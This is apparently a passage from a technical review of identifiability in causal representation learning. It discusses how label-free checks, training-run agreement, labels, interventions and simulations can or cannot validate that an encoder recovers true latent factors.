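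In a rival model, the flag itself is the illness, and its death rate is 25% at A and 17.5% at B. With suitable rates for unflagged patients, this model produces exactly the same records, but its biology differs between the hospitals. No amount of data on flags, hospitals and deaths can distinguish the two models. In Shahin and colleagues' own example, unchanged biology produces a gap of 9.6 percentage points. They also prove that passing the test does not establish shared biology.

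A gap in the comparison would still show that at least one assumption is false, whether that is shared biology or another, such as the assumption that patients with the same representation are equally ill at every hospital. Most label-free checks of an encoder can likewise show that something in the argument is wrong, but not which part.

Measuring the hidden state can remove the ambiguity. Shahin and colleagues prove that a test given to every patient is enough if it captures everything about the illness that affects the outcome and works identically at each hospital. If the illness has only two states, two imperfect tests with independent errors are also enough, provided the hospitals have different mixes of patients.

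### Three uses and the trust they need

Using the outputs as features for a predictor requires the least trust, because the user can measure the predictor's accuracy on held-out data without relying on a theorem. The held-out data must differ from the training data in the way that future data will, and this condition is easy to violate. Shahin and colleagues cite earlier work in which, for most of the common laboratory tests, the presence and timing of an order predicted three-year survival regardless of the result. A predictor that relies on doctors' ordering habits may work well until the hospital changes its policy on ordering tests.

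Reading an output as a named factor, such as hue, also requires that the output change with hue, change with nothing else, and take different values for different hues. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called T-MEX that checks part of this. For each output and factor, it tests whether the output still depends on the factor once all the other factors are known. The score counts the results that differ from the pattern the theorem predicts, so lower is better.

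Conditioning on the other factors avoids the problem that correlated factors cause for R² and MCC. If an output equals the hue, rotation provides no further information about the output once the hue is known, so T-MEX does not report a leak.

Even a perfect encoder can score above zero. With ten factors, ten outputs, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real dependence, the expected score is at most 90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.1 = 5.5. The score is also a poor measure of a leak's size, since even a slight rotation can be detected with a large enough sample. It does not detect folding, because an output that gives two hues the same value still depends on hue alone. Computing the score requires the true factors for a sample of observations.

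Predicting the effect of an intervention requires the strongest guarantee. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* explains that a block guarantee is not enough to estimate an average treatment effect when the treatment or the outcome is a latent factor. Suppose the outcome y is 2 for every untreated patient, and is 0 or 3 with equal probability for treated patients. Treatment lowers the average outcome by 0.5. A block guarantee allows the encoder to output 2^y instead of y. The untreated value is then 4 and the treated average is 4.5, so treatment seems to raise the outcome by 0.5.

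The same guarantee is enough to adjust for a confounder, a variable that influences both treatment and outcome. An analyst adjusts for it by comparing patients who have the same value, and an invertible function does not change which patients those are. Several confounders can even remain mixed in one block.

Even when a model recovers each factor separately, a coordinate may not reliably predict the effect of an action. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives an example with six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two positions on the left and one on the right bring a reward. If an agent chooses a position at random, a model containing only side and reward fits the data exactly, and it predicts a reward two times in three when the agent goes left. But the nearest position on the left has no reward, so an agent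 that goes left by the shortest route never gets a reward.

"Set the side to left" therefore describes several actions with different results. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a model can give wrong predictions even when the factors are identifiable up to order and rescaling, and even when each training environment changed only one factor. Correct predictions require assumptions about every action a user might take, including actions absent from the training data.

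### Agreement between training runs

Retraining with different random seeds is a popular check because it needs no labels. It also appeals because tuning on labelled data transfers poorly. Locatello and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on one data set and compared the resulting models with randomly chosen ones. The chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the data set and score stayed the same, but in only 59.3% when the data set was picked at random and 54.9% when the score was too.

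*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) therefore ranks models by how closely they match others trained with the same settings but different seeds. It assumes that disentangled representations are all alike and that entangled ones all differ from each other. The first assumption relies on an earlier finding that variational autoencoders tend to converge to the same disentangled solution on non-adversarial data sets. The second has less support, and a simple example violates it.

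Take a camera with two pixels and two independent factors, hue z₁ and rotation z₂, each with variance 1. The pixel values are

x₁ = 2(z₁ + z₂) and x₂ = z₁ − z₂.

The learner uses principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions in order of decreasing variance, and then rescales each component to variance 1. The two pixels are already uncorrelated, with variances 8 and 2, so with enough data every run returns (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, up to sign.

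Any two runs agree perfectly after matching signs, but each output has a correlation of only 0.71 with either factor. The representation is statistically but not structurally identifiable at the level of single factors. The pixels contain enough information to separate the factors. If at most one factor is Gaussian, linear ICA would recover both from the same data.

Image models can have a similar weakness. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, found that variational autoencoders disentangle the factors in standard image sets because the variance in the pictures happens to align with those factors. They altered each picture slightly to remove this alignment without changing the factors. The leading variational methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a non-variational method performed as well as before.

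Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If a theorem guarantees that the representation is unique up to a stated ambiguity, and two runs differ by more than that ambiguity, then the data violate an assumption, training did not reach the minimum, or the theorem is false.

### Labels, interventions and simulations

A few hundred labels can test a claim about one factor. If an output has a correlation of 0.9 with hue in 200 labelled pictures, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 0.92. The choice of pictures matters more than a slightly narrower interval. Leaks from other factors into the output are easiest to recognise in a sample where the factors vary independently.

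Labels support claims only about the labelled factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that a user who has labels could train on them, so the proper comparison is with supervised and semi-supervised methods. An identifiable representation is then useful if it matches their accuracy with fewer labels.

Controlled interventions are better suited to naming an output. A user who controls the scene can vary the object's hue through its whole range while holding everything else fixed. The hue output should rise or fall steadily, and the other outputs should not change. Repeating this for teapots and hares would show whether the hue scale reverses between shapes, which a single sweep would miss. The results apply only to the actions tested, so they don't remove the problem that Jørgensen and colleagues describe.

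If experiments on the real system are too expensive, users can simulate data that violate the guarantee's assumptions in the same ways as the real data. For Causal3DIdent, the violations would be seven object classes, a matching error of about 0.1 per factor and a finite set of pictures. Adding one violation at a time shows which of them prevents recovery. The test depends on how well the user knows the real data's violations. Success in the simulation is weak evidence that the method works on real data, but failure is a good reason not to trust it.

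### Where the main effort should go

Theory can be useful without guaranteeing anything about a particular encoder. Yao and colleagues discuss a method by Fumero and co-authors that assumes independent factors but performs well on real images, whose factors are probably dependent. They explain this by treating images of the same class as views that share the information relevant to the class, and Theorem 3.2 allows dependent factors. In a simulation with dependent factors and labels computed from the shared content, the learned representation supported 99% accuracy within 1,000 training steps. This shows that the explanation can work, but nobody has shown that real class labels depend on shared content in the same way.

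The results on Causal3DIdent also support this interpretation. Aligning views while preserving information recovered object class there, even though the theorem does not cover classes.

Gamella and colleagues put more weight on implementation and testing, arguing that the theory is already quite advanced and is "not the only bottleneck". Their best evidence is the multi-view method's failure on the polariser angles, which a theorem with weaker assumptions would not have fixed. They found that few methods had public, documented and tested code, and that preprocessing and network design could change the results drastically. They also see a conflict of interest when researchers validate a method only on synthetic data they produced themselves.

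Reizinger and colleagues want a broader theory that covers training dynamics, finite samples and the effects of architecture and initialisation. They call it Singular Identifiability Theory, by analogy with an extension of statistical learning theory to neural networks. Their main example is SimCLR. Successive theorems explained its loss under increasingly realistic assumptions about augmentation, but they do not explain why some dimensions of the representation collapse or why an earlier layer often works better than the last one. Reizinger and colleagues think a guarantee is valuable only as far as it helps explain what happens in practice.

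So far this is a research programme with open questions and no central theorem. Reizinger and colleagues also suggested, based partly on impressions from a 2024 workshop, that progress from scale was nearing its limits. AI systems have continued to improve quickly since. The case for a broader theory does not depend on that forecast, because a more capable model can still mix its factors.

Another proposal is to guarantee recovery of only the factors that a task needs. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, observe that a robot gripping an object needs the object's position but not the lighting. They model each task as a function of the latent factors and penalise the number of latent coordinates that each task depends on. Suppose a task depends only on the position p, and not on the lighting l. The coordinates p + l and l describe the pictures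 as well as p and l do, but the task then depends on both, since p = (p + l) − l. The penalty therefore favours a separate coordinate for p.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the coordinates used for a task are an invertible function of the true relevant factors alone, provided the task's derivatives vary enough and a second condition holds. If a task depended only on the sum of two positions, the sparsest model would keep the sum and lose the separate positions, which is a problem for naming factors even though the task is unaffected. The second condition links the derivatives of the true and learned models, so nobody can check it without the true factors. In simulations, the method recovered most of the relevant information and little else. On generated pictures of cats with hats, ties or glasses, the researchers had to judge the results by eye. They acknowledge that their guarantee, too,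 is asymptotic.

Much of the disagreement between these positions is about emphasis. Gamella and colleagues treat the failure on the polariser angles as an engineering problem, but it is also the kind of training failure that Reizinger and colleagues want theory to explain. Neither group expects weaker assumptions about the data to be enough on their own.

A more substantial conflict concerns what an encoder should keep. Zheng and colleagues would discard orientation because image classes do not depend on it, but Reizinger and colleagues criticise evaluations that reward an encoder for doing so. The choice depends on whether the user knows the tasks in advance. Reizinger and colleagues themselves say that researchers judge partial guarantees too harshly.

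Jørgensen and colleagues question the other groups' shared goal of recovering a true set of factors. They suggest judging a causal representation by whether its predictions about actions come true, a test that several different representations could pass. That test suits a user who wants to intervene. Whether an output can be read as the object's hue is a narrower question, which a colour measurement can answer.
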